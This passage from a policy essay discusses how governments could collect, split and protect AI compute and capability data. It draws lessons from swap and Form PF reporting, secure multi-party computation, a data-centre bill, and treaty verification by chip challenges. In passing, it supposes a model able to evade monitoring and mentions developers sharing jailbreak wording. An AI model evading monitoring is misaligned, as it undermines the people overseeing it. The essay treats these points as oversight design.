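The government could divide the data among several holders by purpose. A regulator would hold filings from named developers on compute, dangerous capabilities and research automation. A statistical body would publish totals. Developers would exchange only threat reports with each other. Kolt and colleagues propose a similar division, but without a statistical body.

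Suppose the imaginary developer plans its run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP under this arrangement. It notifies the regulator before training and files the final compute total afterwards. The regulator sends the total to the statistical body, which adds it to the other developers' figures and publishes the sum if it satisfies the p-percent rule. If the developer discovers a jailbreak, it sends its rivals only the wording that same day, without the model's test scores, release date or other details of the run.

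Data should move only from the regulator to the statistical body. Developers would then need to file only once, with the regulator, which could act on what they file. The statistical body could keep its promise not to use any company's answers against that company.

A third copy of the data would give thieves another target. If each holder has a 5% yearly risk of a breach, as assumed earlier, the chance that a given developer's figures leak in a year would rise from about 10% to 14%. The statistical body could avoid keeping a copy by doing its calculations on the regulator's computers and taking away only the totals.

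Some threat reports would also reveal how capable a model is. If a developer found that its model could evade monitoring, the developer could immediately tell the other companies about the weakness in the monitoring and let the regulator decide whether they need to know more.

### Lessons from derivatives trading

American financial regulators have tried letting supervised private companies hold data that the law requires others to report. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required traders to report every swap to a swap data repository, a private company that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises. A swap is a contract to exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. The aim was to let the commission spot positions large enough to endanger the financial system.

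More than a year after reporting began, the commission still could not do this. In *Disruptive Data*, a speech he gave as a commissioner, O'Malia (2014) blamed rules that had not prescribed standard fields or formats. Four repositories held the data, and the commission had no database that combined them. Its staff had to search each repository's website and scroll through more than 200 columns for each swap. Two economists worked full-time to produce one weekly report.

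The commission's staff had told O'Malia that they could not find the "London Whale" in the data. The London Whale was a JPMorgan Chase trader whose bets cost the bank more than $6 billion in 2012. The commission was receiving an enormous amount of information but could not spot the kind of danger it was supposed to look for.

The problems lasted for years. SIFMA's *House Ag Subcommittee on G20 Swap Data Reporting* records that five years after the act passed, the subcommittee's chairman still saw major gaps in turning the data into useful oversight. *CFTC does the right thing on trade reporting*, a trade press article, describes the commission's draft specifications for 120 data elements as a late attempt to fix problems it had created. Companies did not have to follow the revised rules until December 2022, almost ten years after reporting began.

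One swap repository handled 60 million messages a week, while five AI developers might report a few dozen large training runs a year, few enough for an official to compare by hand. But the official would have to go back to each company to correct for different definitions of training compute. If several private institutes are to hold AI data, the regulator should write the definitions before the first filing and require every institute to use the same format.

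American and European rules could also require companies to report the same trade twice. O'Malia wanted the two sides to recognise each other's repositories and agree on a common format. An American reporting law could likewise let developers reuse the compute figures they prepare for the EU's AI Office, provided both governments count fine-tuning and synthetic data the same way.

### Lessons from private funds

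Advisers to hedge funds and other private funds report directly to the government on Form PF, a confidential form that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the CFTC introduced after the financial crisis. The public sees only statistics drawn from these filings. The SEC's *Private Funds Statistics* explains that the SEC anonymises the published figures and then aggregates, rounds or masks them where necessary. So one agency can keep companies' filings confidential and still publish useful statistics.

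The statistics come out slowly, however. The figures for the first quarter of 2025 reflect filings that arrived up to 13 November, more than seven months after the quarter ended. That delay is acceptable for measuring economic effects but not for monitoring research automation. Regulators can use the filings sooner. A staff report, SEC (2025), notes that regulators had less visibility into private funds before Form PF, and that the funds' net assets had more than tripled from about $5 trillion in early 2013.

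Form PF has also grown, and the two commissions are now trying to shrink it. They adopted changes in February 2024, partly to deal with reporting errors and poor data quality, and have since postponed them four times. CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026) moved the date from October 2026 to July 2027, more than two years after the original deadline. In April 2026 the commissions proposed raising the general filing threshold from $150 million in private fund assets to $1 billion, according to an SEC fact sheet (SEC, 2026). The proposal would also remove reports on particular events that had proved duplicative, inconsistent or unhelpful, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

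The filings may still have been useful. The present commissioners favour lighter regulation, and the two commissions acknowledged that a delay would deprive them of useful information if markets ran into trouble in the meantime. But the form's questions served more than one purpose. SEC commissioner Peirce (2026) pointed out that the underlying statute was mainly meant to inform the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, though the statute also allows questions that help protect investors. An AI reporting law could require officials to state the purpose of each question and to drop any they had not used within, say, three years.

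### Adding up figures without seeing them

Companies can use secure multi-party computation to calculate a total without giving their figures to anyone. Suppose developers A, B and C used 5, 3 and 1 × 10^26 FLOP. Each splits its number into three otherwise random pieces whose sum ends in the right two digits. For example, A splits 5 into 47, 81 and 77, which add up to 205 and so end in 05. Each developer keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others.

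| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure, 5 | 47 | 81 | 77 |
| B's figure, 3 | 17 | 50 | 36 |
| C's figure, 1 | 94 | 29 | 78 |
| Last two digits of the sum | 58 | 60 | 91 |

Each developer announces only the bottom number in its own column. Those numbers add up to 209, and the last two digits, 09, give the correct total of 9 × 10^26 FLOP. A cannot infer anything about either company's figure from the 17 it has seen from B and the 94 from C. Employers in Boston have used this kind of calculation to measure the pay gap between men and women without showing each other their payrolls.

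A can still subtract its own figure from the total to learn that B and C used 4 × 10^26 between them, and if B and C share their figures, they can work out A's exactly. A more elaborate calculation could apply the p-percent rule before the total is released, but it could not stop two companies from sharing their figures.

The method also does not detect false inputs. If C enters 3 instead of 1, the total is 11 and the arithmetic still looks correct. Someone still has to compare C's figure with its logs and electricity bills. If one verifier did this for all the developers, it would see every input, and all the data could again be stolen from a single holder. Giving each developer a different verifier would avoid that.

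Secure computation therefore suits industry totals for statistics or forecasting, but it would be of little use to a regulator that needs to know which company is training a dangerous model.

### The data-centre reporting bill

Data collected for different purposes can easily end up with separate holders, even when the figures overlap. The *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, a bill that members of both houses of Congress introduced in June, would require operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that threshold is equivalent to about 36,000 chips. The imaginary developer's site, with 100,000 chips and 140 megawatts, would be well above it.

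Rep. Nanette Barragán's bill would require AI data center operators to report on electricity, water, pollution, noise and electronic waste. The EPA would publish the reports as far as practicable, leaving out confidential commercial information. If an operator filed nothing for six months after a deadline, the agency could impose a penalty based on the site's size and the length of the delay. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that the bill sets no dollar amount and that its 2024 predecessor would have made reporting voluntary.

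The EPA is a sensible holder for this purpose, because it understands pollution and has no reason to ask about a model's abilities. But the operator would have to report both its electricity use and its "performance per watt". If the EPA defined performance as computing work, anyone could multiply the two figures to estimate the site's computing capacity. At full power, the imaginary site would use about 1.2 million megawatt-hours a year. Its chips can each perform roughly 7 × 10^11 operations per joule, so the site could perform at most about 3 × 10^27 operations in the year. That same figure might be secret under a safety or trade law.

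The combined figure would not show how the operator divided the work between training and serving customers. An annual report would reach the EPA too late to help it notice a dangerous training run. It would also be of limited use to grid operators, who need to know about future demand. The bill partly addresses this by ordering a separate study with forecasts for the next two, five and ten years.

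Other bills would add other holders. One measure before the U.S. Congress would require data centres of 25 megawatts or more to report annually to the state they are in. The House passed a bill on electricity costs by 417 votes to 3 in September, but Senate Democrats blocked it. Its threshold is 100 megawatts, so a developer with a 60-megawatt site would report to the EPA and the site's state but fall outside the electricity bill.

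Using separate holders has the advantage that no single office sees everything. But it makes reports harder to check against one another, particularly if one law requires reporting by site, another by company and a third by model. Financial regulators dealt with part of this problem by giving every company that trades a standard identifier. Congress could do the same for AI companies, data centres and large training runs. Identifiers would also make it easier to combine the data for new uses, so Congress should specify in law which office may match the records and for what purpose.

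### What a foreign government would need to see

A limit agreed between states needs different evidence. Suppose two countries agree that no developer in either may use more than 10^27 FLOP on a training run. Each government would want to know how many advanced chips the other country has, where its large data centres are and whether any run has exceeded the limit. It would not need to know the companies' names, how many customers they have or what their models can do.

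The chip count would have to be quite accurate. At 40% utilisation, about 160,000 of the chips in the earlier example could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 180 days. If a country had 10 million such chips, inspectors would have to account for more than 98% of them to rule out a secret run of that size. The hidden chips would draw about 225 megawatts, which is hard to conceal at one site but easier to conceal across several.

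Belfield proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to monitor how each country regulates its own developers. National regulators could then keep the named filings, while the agency checked their work and inspected some sites. He describes sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not reply in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns only whether it is in use. If a tenth of a site's chips were working on a hidden run, 50 random challenges would have about a 0.5% chance of missing all of them. This works only for chips the auditor knows about.

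Even basic facts can be sensitive between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the location or capacity of a country's data centres could reveal other strategic information. Its suggestions include neutral data centres that the states would build and guard together, and confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that keeps data hidden while a program runs. One government could supply a model and the other the test questions. After both had reviewed the testing program, each would learn the result but not the other's input. The board doubts that this protection would hold against every state's intelligence services, so a government would be unwise to rely on it for its most valuable models.

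Belfield would press states to cooperate by letting them import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. That would have less effect on a state that makes its own chips. Whatever the penalty, each government would also need the right to request an inspection of a site that the other had not declared, because a state that wanted to cheat would leave a data centre off its list.
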